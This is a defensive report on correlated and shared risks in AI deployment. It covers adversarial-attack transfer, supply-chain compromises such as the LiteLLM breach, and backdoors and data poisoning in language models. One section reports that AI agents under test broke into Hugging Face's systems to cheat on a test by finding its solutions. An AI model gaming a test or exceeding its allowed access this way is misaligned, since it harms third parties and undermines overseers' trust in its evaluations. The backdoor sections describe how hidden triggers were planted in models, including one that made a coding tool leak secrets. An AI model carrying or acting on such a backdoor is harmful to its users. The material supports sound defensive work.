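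A deployer can't test every attack from every model an attacker might practice on. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest testing with a few practice models chosen by their similarity to the deployer's model. They measure similarity with a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two models respond internally to the same inputs. At least one practice model should be similar to the deployer's (about 0.55 or higher for image models) and at least one dissimilar (0.35 or lower). Cox and Bunzel haven't tested how well this works.

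Similarity seems to be an incomplete guide to whether an attack will transfer, at least between language models. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that within a family of related models, attacks transferred best between the most similar ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so attacks tended to transfer slightly less well between more similar models. A deployer therefore can't assume that an attack worked out on a dissimilar model will fail on its own.

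### Copies and descendants of one base

Exact copies of a model with the same settings give the same output for the same input, apart from deliberate randomness and tiny rounding differences. An attack that works on one copy should therefore work on all of them, unless a deployer's filters, instructions or quantisation stop it.

Fine-tuning offers less protection than deployers might hope. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public speech model on its own recordings to transcribe doctors' dictation. The hospital keeps the new weights private, but an attacker can still download the original model. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks developed on original models work on fine-tuned versions. They used two versions of OpenAI's Whisper and two models from Meta, each fine-tuned separately for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They used the public models to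 prepare nearly imperceptible noise, then played it to the fine-tuned models without using those models to adjust the attack.

They measured word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. It can exceed 100% because a model may add words that nobody said. The averages over the 12 combinations of model and language were:

| Model | Errors on ordinary speech | Errors under attack |
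|---|---|---|
| Public base | 24.5% | 136% |
| Fine-tuned | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuned with standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned with TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Under attack, an ordinary fine-tuned model made almost as many errors as there were words. The weakness persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. The attacks only made the transcripts wrong and didn't insert words of the attacker's choice. A doctor would probably notice a page of nonsense. A plausible transcript with the wrong dose would be more dangerous, but the experiment didn't test whether an attack could produce one.

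Image models also inherit weaknesses. Developers often build an image classifier by adding a few layers to a public model, called a backbone. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between practice models and targets. Attacks prepared with only the backbone were nearly as effective as attacks prepared with full access to the finished classifier.

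The researchers also found that these attacks beat a strong method that queries the target. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because they allowed that method only ten queries per image, and such methods normally need at least a thousand. In another test, attackers fine-tuned their own practice models from the backbone. Those attacks were much less effective when the target's developer had retrained all the weights instead of only the added layers.

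*One Leak Away* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models, where attacks prepared on a model's own base model transfer to it significantly better than attacks prepared on unrelated base models.

### Models from different developers

Attacks can also transfer between models with no known common base. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using three open image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers that other programs can use. They then tested the images on 24 models that accept both pictures and text. An attack succeeded if the model described the altered image much as it would describe a different picture chosen by the researchers. They used a language model to judge how closely the descriptions matched.

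The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and at least 62% of the time against each. It succeeded 81.7% of the time against 14 other widely used models. Halving the largest permitted change to the image reduced the average for six of the commercial models from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning before answering didn't reliably protect the models. On the newer GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with a lot of it.

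Six earlier attacks scored between 0.6% and 65.5% on the same ten models. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found a good attack, and a deployer shouldn't treat it as a lasting property of the model.

Some of these models may also have more parts in common than they appear to. The highest rate, 95.5%, was for LLaVA, whose image encoder belongs to the same CLIP family as the three practice encoders. Commercial developers often don't disclose their encoders, so the experiment can't show how much of the transfer comes from common parts and how much from similar training.

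Wertheizer and colleagues studied transferred attacks on language-model safeguards. Among the five undefended models they tested, the highest average success rate was 36%, for Mistral-7B.

### Breaking the link to the base

A deployer who fine-tunes a public base model can practise attacks on that base, just as an attacker can. Nafez and colleagues prepared attacks on the base and trained the fine-tuned model to transcribe the altered recordings correctly. They also trained it on attacks that affected both models, and kept its internal response to altered speech close to the base model's response to clean speech. This method, listed in the table as TransferBreaker, left the model 2.5 percentage points worse on ordinary speech than plain fine-tuning did.

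An attacker who knows the training method can apply it to the same base model with different data and practise attacks on the result. Attacks developed this way produced error rates of 37% to 49% in tests of three models in two languages. So the hospital gains a good deal of protection, but keeping its weights and recordings private doesn't stop an attacker from making a fairly useful imitation of its model.

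Others have tried adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive adapters on three language models. Attacks prepared on each original model often succeeded against it but never against the adapted copy. (The adapters cut the average success rate of all the attacks tested to below 0.01%, according to the paper's summary, but its results table gives 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%.) Wertheizer and colleagues used a different adapter, and the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral fell from 36% to 1.1%.

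This protection is weaker if the attacker can study the adapted model. One kind of attack still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time when Wertheizer and colleagues aimed it directly at their two largest defended models. If thousands of deployers download the same public adapter, attackers can download it too, and those deployers are again running exact copies. Adapters therefore probably work best against transferred attacks when each deployer makes its own and keeps it private. Like a host's filters, adapters don't restrict anyone who runs their own copy of the model.

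### When one model's defence endangers another

Adversarial training, the standard defence against altered inputs, adds such inputs to the training data with the correct answers so that the model learns to handle them. This makes the model harder to attack directly, but can also make it more useful for developing attacks on other models.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 kinds of image model. They measured transfer by preparing attacks on eight smaller models and trying them on 16 larger ones, using 2,000 images. The table shows how often the attacked models still classified the images correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

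| Attack prepared on | Accuracy of ordinary models | Accuracy of adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected models well against attacks prepared on ordinary models. But attacks prepared on adversarially trained models worked better against both kinds of model, and were extremely effective against other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues suggest that the training leads different models to rely on similar features, which gives them a common weakness.

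An attacker who can choose which model to practise on will pick an adversarially trained one. Against that attacker, the adversarially trained targets did worse than the ordinary ones, with an accuracy of 13.2% compared with 26.6%. Adversarial training also tends to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary images, which may explain part of this gap. It can't explain the drop from 48.1% to 13.2%, because both figures are for the same adversarially trained targets.

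A developer that publishes a hardened image model may therefore protect its own users against direct attacks while making everyone else's models easier to attack. The weakest-link and best-shot rules don't allow for this, because under both, extra effort by one party never harms the others. The harm from each further release is probably small, because attackers can already download hardened models, including the ones from this experiment.

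Adapters can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues prepared attacks on a Qwen model and tried them on Yi-1.5-9B, a model from another developer. The attacks succeeded 25% of the time without the team's adapter on the Qwen model and 51% with it. With a Llama model, the adapter reduced the success rate against Yi from 47% to 11%. A developer can't tell whether an adapter will make attacks more or less likely to work on other people's models without testing those models as well as its own.

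### The monoculture argument

In 2003, Dan Geer and six co-authors published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft's software. They argued that when nearly all computers run the same operating system, one flaw can let a single attack spread through nearly all of them. They called this uniformity a monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. In the beta-factor model, a monoculture has a high β.

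Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan extended the idea from software to decisions in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that a shared algorithm can make a group worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces and nobody attacks it.

In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. An algorithm has a 50% chance of ranking her first, 27% second and 23% third. Each firm also has its own recruiter, for whom those chances would be 45%, 30% and 25%. The two recruiters rank the applicants independently, and the firms choose in random order.

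If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her if the algorithm ranks her in its top two, which happens 77% of the time. If both rely on their recruiters, the first firm to choose hires her 45% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter prefers her to the other remaining applicant 60% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 78% of the time (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.60). The less accurate recruiters do slightly better together because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake.

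However, neither firm has a reason to be the only one to go back to its recruiter. A firm's chance of hiring her is 38.5% if both use the algorithm, and would drop to 37.5% if only that firm stopped. It therefore makes sense for each firm to keep using the algorithm, even though the two together do slightly worse than before.

Using different models would avoid this problem if they made different mistakes. In 2025, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so the extra agreement doesn't come entirely from common training data or methods. But larger and more accurate models had highly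 correlated errors even when they had different developers and designs. So a deployer that buys the best models from two developers may get less variety than it expects.

These are errors on ordinary questions, and two models can make the same mistakes there without being vulnerable to the same attack. The image results are more direct evidence about attacks, and they also show that switching to another developer's model gives little protection.

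### The cost of diversity

If deployers use several kinds of software or model, defenders have more to protect and fewer people working on each part. Suppose everyone uses one serving engine with a dangerous flaw, and each of 60 researchers has an independent 5% chance of finding it in a year. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

Now suppose the deployers split evenly between three engines, each with its own flaw, and 20 researchers study each engine. Each group has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of missing its engine's flaw. The average deployer is therefore almost eight times as likely to be running an engine with an undiscovered flaw. The chance that every deployer is running one is still 4.6%, because all three groups would have to miss their engine's flaw.

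In return, an attacker who finds one flaw can reach only a third of the deployers. Attackers also have to divide their efforts, which may make up for some of the defenders' losses. Diversity is therefore better for an insurer or government worried about mass failures, but a deployer concerned only with its own safety may be better off with the engine that everyone else is studying.

How much diversity helps also depends on how a deployer uses it. If the hospital uses one speech model in some wards and a different one in others, it has to protect both, and an attacker can pick the easier one. If it instead runs both models on every recording and asks a person to check any disagreement, an attack escapes notice only if it makes both models produce the same wrong words. This protects the hospital much better but doubles the computing and adds work for staff.

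Programs written independently may still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Three serving engines written by three teams could likewise share some mistakes, which would make the benefit of splitting smaller than in the example.

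### When several filters are really one

Several layers of protection can all depend on the same filter model without the deployer realizing it. The hospital might check patients' photographs at its gateway, again in the application, and a third time through a paid outside service. If all three checks use the same image classifier with the same settings, a picture that gets past the first will get past the other two.

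Suppose two checks each miss a fraction m of harmful pictures, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss a picture is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each check fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time. If the checks are identical, the correlation is 1 and both fail 10% of the time, so the second check adds nothing.

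Changing the settings on one copy doesn't create a second layer either. If two copies of a filter give each picture the same score but use different cutoffs for blocking, the stricter copy blocks everything the other would. The hospital could switch off the more lenient copy and get the same protection.

A filter model can still provide two partly separate layers if it checks different text each time, such as the request and then the answer. For example, a patient may disguise the purpose of a request well enough to pass the first check, but the second may still catch the assistant's answer if it states the harmful information plainly. The second check no longer helps if the attacker can get the assistant to disguise its answer as well.

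Two different filters may also fail together. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to detect unsafe images. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unaltered images and Claude 65.7%. If their misses were independent, only about 8% of unsafe images would get past both. After the attack, the detection rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. Even if the two models never detected the same image, together they would catch only 10.1%, so about nine in ten would get through.

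A filter may also be related to the model it protects. Meta made its Llama Guard filters by fine-tuning Llama models, so a deployer that runs Llama behind Llama Guard may have two descendants of one base model, with some of the same weaknesses. The filter can still be useful, because its training and task differ from the main model's. But the deployer can't estimate the combined protection by multiplying the two failure rates. It would have to test both layers together against attacks prepared on their common base.

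## What happens when a shared source is compromised?

An attacker who takes over a shared source can put harmful code into a file that deployers trust, and the deployers will download and install it themselves, as they would any other update. By contrast, someone with a picture that fools a popular image filter still has to send it to each deployer separately.

The shared source may be a registry, a site that distributes files from many publishers, such as PyPI for Python software, Docker Hub for container images or Hugging Face for models. The source may also be the account a component's maintainer uses to publish releases, or a tool that many projects run while building their software. A breach at a shared source can harm everyone who relies on it, while a breach at an ordinary deployer harms only that deployer and its users.

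### How far one bad release reaches

Suppose N deployers use a component, and a fraction a of them automatically install the newest release every T hours. If a malicious release is available for w hours, and w is no longer than T, the number of deployers that install it is about

N × a × w/T

If 30% of 10,000 deployers install the newest release once a day, the malicious release would reach about 83 of them in 40 minutes, 1,375 in 11 hours, and all 3,000 in a full day. The other 7,000 would avoid it, even if their security was otherwise poor. Exposure to a bad release therefore depends mostly on how a deployer handles updates and how soon somebody notices the problem.

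Each deployer also has a great many sources. The 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied resolve to 11,508 packages. If each package had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would have one is

1 − 0.99999^11,508 ≈ 11%

A hospital can lower that figure by using fewer packages or by reducing its chance of installing a bad release before anyone notices the problem. Protecting its own machines better doesn't lower it.

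### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a library that gives applications one interface to many models, had 95 million downloads in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). In March 2026, attackers reached it through Trivy, Aqua Security's free tool for scanning software for known flaws.

The attack on Trivy began in late February. Aqua disclosed it on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the attackers may have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March, they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, which runs Trivy during automated builds, to code that stole credentials.

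Malicious copies of Trivy stayed on Docker Hub for more than three days. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned customers who had downloaded certain versions, including the one labelled "latest", that attackers might have stolen their passwords and keys. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* acknowledges that the attackers got back into the company's systems after its first attempt to shut them out.

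LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their software for flaws. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three weaknesses in this process. The build system didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version. It ran every step, from testing to publishing, in one shared environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the malicious version of Trivy ran during a routine scan and gave the attackers those credentials.

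At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. They uploaded version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the theft could begin even if no program was using LiteLLM.

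A mistake in that extra file exposed the attack. It made the malware start more and more copies of itself until a machine at the company FutureSearch crashed, and FutureSearch reported the release to PyPI.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, after which PyPI quarantined them. An anonymous online timeline, *LiteLLM Backdoor*, gives about three hours. LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal, so its figure is more reliable. But it is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, in which FutureSearch discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first release. LiteLLM warns everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions.

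LiteLLM's 95 million downloads a month average out to about 88,000 in 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because many of those downloads would have been of older versions and one organisation's machines can download a package thousands of times.

There is no reliable count of the victims. LiteLLM's update describes who may be affected but names nobody, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that none of FutureSearch's own users were affected. In *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the security company Minimus estimates that the whole campaign affected at least 1,000 business environments, but it doesn't explain how it got that number.

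Some victims may be sources themselves, as LiteLLM was. If each compromised source leads on average to r others, and r is below 1, a single breach eventually compromises about 1/(1 − r) sources. That is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the compromises can keep spreading until defenders stop them. LiteLLM's build system raised r unnecessarily by giving a scanner access to the credentials for publishing releases, which it didn't need. Dholakia and Jaff have since begun running tests, scans and publishing in separate environments and replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones.

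### Why the official image was safe

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its developers pin its dependencies to exact versions and the build didn't use the malicious PyPI packages. A deployer who built its own image that morning and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have received a malicious package. So could a deployer who had never chosen LiteLLM but used another component, such as an AI agent framework, that depended on LiteLLM without pinning it.

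The image's users may also have been lucky. LiteLLM's build environment held credentials for publishing container images, so the attackers might have been able to release a malicious image too. Pinning the image's dependencies wouldn't have protected anyone who downloaded it.

How well pinning works depends on what the deployer pins to. Whoever controls a project can point a version label at different code. Projects that had pinned Trivy's companion tool to one of the 76 altered labels therefore ran the attackers' code without changing anything themselves. Pinning to a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, is safer. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches and the installation fails.

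Pinning also holds back security fixes. A middle course is to install new releases after a waiting period, as Dholakia and Jaff plan to do. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, but not the malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, which were available for about 79 hours.

Waiting to install a new release works partly because other people install it sooner and may discover malware in it. FutureSearch discovered the malware by running it, and only because the attackers had made a mistake. If every deployer waited a week, somebody would still have to examine new releases during that week, or the malware would reach everyone a week later.

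The choice of registry can also determine who is harmed. In October 2026, someone published a tampered version of the code-editor extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on Open VSX, a registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. The tampered version let the attackers log in to users' machines. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), it was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them.

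Nobody has reported a malicious version on Microsoft's marketplace, which supplies the same extension to users of Microsoft's own editor. Cursor relies on Open VSX because Microsoft's terms don't allow other companies' editors to use its marketplace. A programmer who installed the extension in Cursor that day would have been in danger, while one who installed what looked like the same extension in Microsoft's editor would not.

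### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker in control of Hugging Face could alter far more than one library. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions.

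The agents got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's automatic dataset-processing software to run their code on a Hugging Face machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents then took fuller control of the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of computers managed together) over a weekend. One shared credential gave the highest level of access to a cluster, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents entered the production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

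In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to the technical report, as quoted by Schneier, the agents accessed five customer datasets. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or applications. It also checked its software packages and container images and found them clean.

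This was good news for the site's users, but it doesn't show that the registry could withstand an attacker who wanted to alter models. The agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to change anybody's files. Dubach also cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of unauthorised packages doesn't prove the agents lacked the access to publish them.

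Some model files use Pickle, a format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Attackers have hidden malicious programs in such files, according to F5 Labs researchers in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. An intruder who replaced a popular model with a malicious file could take over the machines that loaded it. The researchers warn that scanning a repository for malicious files doesn't guarantee that the files in it are safe.

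The intruder could instead change only the weights. The hospital's search model, for example, might rank any document containing a certain phrase first and otherwise work normally. Removing the intruder from the registry wouldn't repair the copies deployers had already downloaded.

### How cheaply someone can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a chosen trigger. An attacker can plant one without breaking into any system, by publishing web text that a developer later uses for training. Earlier studies assumed the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

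*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted a model that wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish.

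Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens of text. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so together they made up 0.00016% of that text. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the text, as one earlier study assumed, poisoning the same model would have taken about 155,000 documents.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

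It is less clear how dangerous this would be in practice. Gibberish is easy to notice, and a more useful backdoor might need more documents. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team didn't test whether backdoors planted in the original training text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

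Someone who alters a finished model can avoid that last problem. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026 by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes how the company planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. The fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one rented processor, and the whole project cost less than $50.

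The model made OpenAI's Codex coding tool hand over a project's passwords and keys in all 50 tests with the trigger, and behaved correctly in all 50 without it. Fifty tests can't rule out an error rate of several per cent, but few deployers would notice errors that rare.

ProjectDiscovery was particularly concerned about models modified to stop refusing requests, because people often download them without checking them. A fraudster who downloads one to write scam emails may be running a model that another criminal has backdoored.

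In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and others from Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered only 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model's 176 billion parameters include a memory component that looks up stored values for short sequences of words, and the researchers changed only the parameters that control how the model uses those values.

Researchers trained two altered versions of a model, each to respond to a different set of harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the trigger, the first gave harmful answers to 47.8% of its requests and the second to 64.0%. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. The second version also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original model, a gap small enough to be chance.

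This backdoor removes refusals, which anyone can already do to their own copy of an open-weight model. It matters more to hosts, because if several of them unknowingly ran the altered model, a customer who knew the trigger could get past its refusals at all of them. Any separate filters would still apply.

### Testing for a backdoor

A deployer testing a model for backdoors doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possibility. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion combinations. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 32 years, and the tester would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared.

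Researchers are therefore looking for signs of a backdoor that don't depend on guessing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoored models that could help, but the company describes this as groundwork for a practical scanner. The need extends beyond one family of models. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted backdoors in five open-weight models with different designs and concluded that clean-looking output doesn't show whether someone has altered the weights.

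### What a signature proves

Checking whether a file has changed is much easier. A publisher signs a file by using a private key to produce a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. Provenance records can also show, for example, which source code and build process produced it.

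Altering even one of a model's parameters changes the hash. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. But it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed the list.

The table shows what two common checks can do.

| Attack | Pinned hash | Publisher's signature |
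|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file after its release | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone uses a stolen account to publish a new version | Blocks it until the deployer changes the pin | Detects it, unless the attacker also has the signing key |
| Someone poisons the training data before release | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it |
| The publisher plants a backdoor | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it, but shows whose key signed the file |

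The LiteLLM attack relied on a stolen account. LiteLLM now signs its container images. Signatures on the PyPI packages could have exposed the malicious releases if users had checked them and the signing key hadn't been stored with the stolen credentials. Comparing the packages with the project's public source code would also have exposed them, because the attackers never changed that code. After the attack, LiteLLM compared earlier releases with the source code, and they matched.

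Signatures are harder to use for models that others have repackaged. A quantised model has a different hash from the original even if the repackager was honest, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The hospital can check that its copy came from a particular repackager, but it then has to trust that repackager or repeat the conversion and compare the results.

Many models come with a chat template, a small file that arranges the user's messages in the form the model expects. An attacker can hide instructions in this file without touching the weights, so deployers need to check it too. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* (2026) counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that evidence of where their templates came from was largely missing. A template is at least readable, so a deployer can compare it with the developer's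 version.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise deployers to find out where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A deployer can then limit the damage from anything both checks miss. If the hospital blocks outgoing connections from the machine that runs its model, a backdoor in the model can't send patients' messages directly to an outsider. The block wouldn't stop the model from putting a dangerous mistake in a reply to a patient, so someone would still have to read the drafts.

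## Can a shared flaw be repaired for everyone?

A provider that runs a closed-weight model can repair a flaw for all its customers at once, because their requests go to copies it controls. If someone finds a phrase that gets past the model's safeguards, the provider can block the phrase and later retrain the model, and a hospital using the service benefits without doing anything. A developer whose model runs on several hosts has to update each of them. The developer may also keep an older version running for customers who don't want their assistant's behaviour to change, but it can decide when to switch that version off. But a bad change also reaches everyone at once.

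Deployers of shared software such as vLLM have to install each patch themselves, so it protects only those who do. Flaws in public weights are even harder to repair. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to use it, and the old copies keep working.

### A flaw copied between projects

A patch for one program doesn't repair the same flaw in programs that have copied its code. In November 2025, the company Oligo Security described a flaw it named ShadowMQ, which had spread between serving engines through copied code.

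A large model often runs on several processors or machines, and the parts of the serving engine send messages to one another. Several engines sent these messages with a library called ZeroMQ and used a function that rebuilds each incoming message with Pickle, the format that can also hide a malicious program in a model file. The engines didn't check who sent a message, so anyone able to connect could send one containing a program, and the engine would run it. An attacker could use this to read users' prompts, steal the model or mine cryptocurrency.

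Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta fixed it that October. Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other projects. The vulnerable file in one of them, SGLang, begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. It is less clear whether vLLM's developers took the code from Meta, since they may have chosen the same convenient function themselves.

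The table shows where the repairs stood in November 2025. The identifiers come from CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws.

| Project | Identifier | Date of fix or disclosure | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Fixed by replacing Pickle with a data-only format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | New default engine without the flaw |
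| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Fixed by checking that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Fixed by replacing Pickle |
| SGLang | None | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None | Not fixed |

Oligo counts vLLM as fixed, but The Hacker News points out that its developers left the flaw in the old engine and made a different engine the default. That protects a deployer who upgrades and keeps the default settings, but not one who deliberately keeps using the old engine.

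The missing identifiers matter because many security tools warn deployers about a flaw by looking up its CVE number. SGLang's users could have scanned their systems and found nothing while still running the vulnerable code. Meta's public fix came seven months before vLLM's and may also have helped attackers, who could read it and search other projects for the same mistake.

An attacker had to reach the engine's message port to use the flaw, so not every affected installation was open to attack. If the engine accepted messages only from its own machine, or a firewall blocked outside connections, a stranger on the internet couldn't send it anything. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly on working model servers. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so this isn't a count of vulnerable engines. A hospital that had blocked outside connections to the port was safe from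 strangers before any patch existed, though an intruder already inside its network could still have used the flaw.

### How quickly deployers install a fix

Suppose a fraction u of deployers never install a patch, and the rest install it after a random delay that averages m days. If those who haven't yet installed it are equally likely to do so on any given day, the share still exposed after t days is

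E(t) = u + (1 − u)e^(−t/m)

In an invented example, u is 10% and m is 30 days. After 90 days, 0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−3), or about 14.5%, are still exposed. The table compares this with three variations.

| Situation | Exposed after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% never patch, 30-day average delay | 81% | 43% | 14.5% |
| Average delay falls to 15 days | 66% | 22% | 10% |
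| Only 5% never patch | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Deployers must first wait for another component | 98% | 76% | 28% |

Speeding up the willing deployers helps most in the first few weeks. Persuading the unwilling ones makes almost no difference at first, but after 90 days it helps about as much.

The last row covers a flaw in a transitive dependency. If an AI agent framework requires an old version of a library, the framework's developers have to update it before deployers can install the repaired library. The table assumes that this update also takes 30 days on average. The share exposed after 90 days almost doubles, even though each deployer acts as quickly as before.

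Real adoption varies a great deal. Log4j, a Java library that records what programs do, had a flaw called Log4Shell that let attackers take over a machine by getting it to record a particular line of text. The maintainers published a fix in December 2021. About two years later, the security company Veracode examined applications that used Log4j and found that roughly 3% still had a vulnerable version. This is much better than the invented 10%, but few flaws have had as much publicity, and Veracode's customers were already paying someone to check their software. About a third of the applications used an older version of Log4j, which its maintainers had stopped repairing in 2015. Log4Shell didn't affect that version, but people using it would get no official fix for the next flaw.

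Large companies can be slow to patch. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), a Red Hat executive estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat sells help with patching, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. In the formula, an average delay of 40 days would leave 19.5% exposed after 90 days.

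The available evidence on AI serving software mostly comes from servers that strangers can reach. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, had a flaw called Bleeding Llama that let outsiders read a server's memory, including passwords and other users' conversations. According to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026), Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, and the security firm Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

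If those servers' owners had followed the invented curve, 19% of the servers, or about 57,000, would still have been vulnerable on the day of the disclosure. The real number may have been much higher. In an undated scan by Malware Patrol, only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 reachable Ollama servers ran the latest release, and 13% ran version 0.5.7, far older than the one with the fix. But not every old release has a dangerous flaw, and people who leave a server open to strangers are probably worse than average at updating it, so the 7% is probably too low for Ollama users as a whole.

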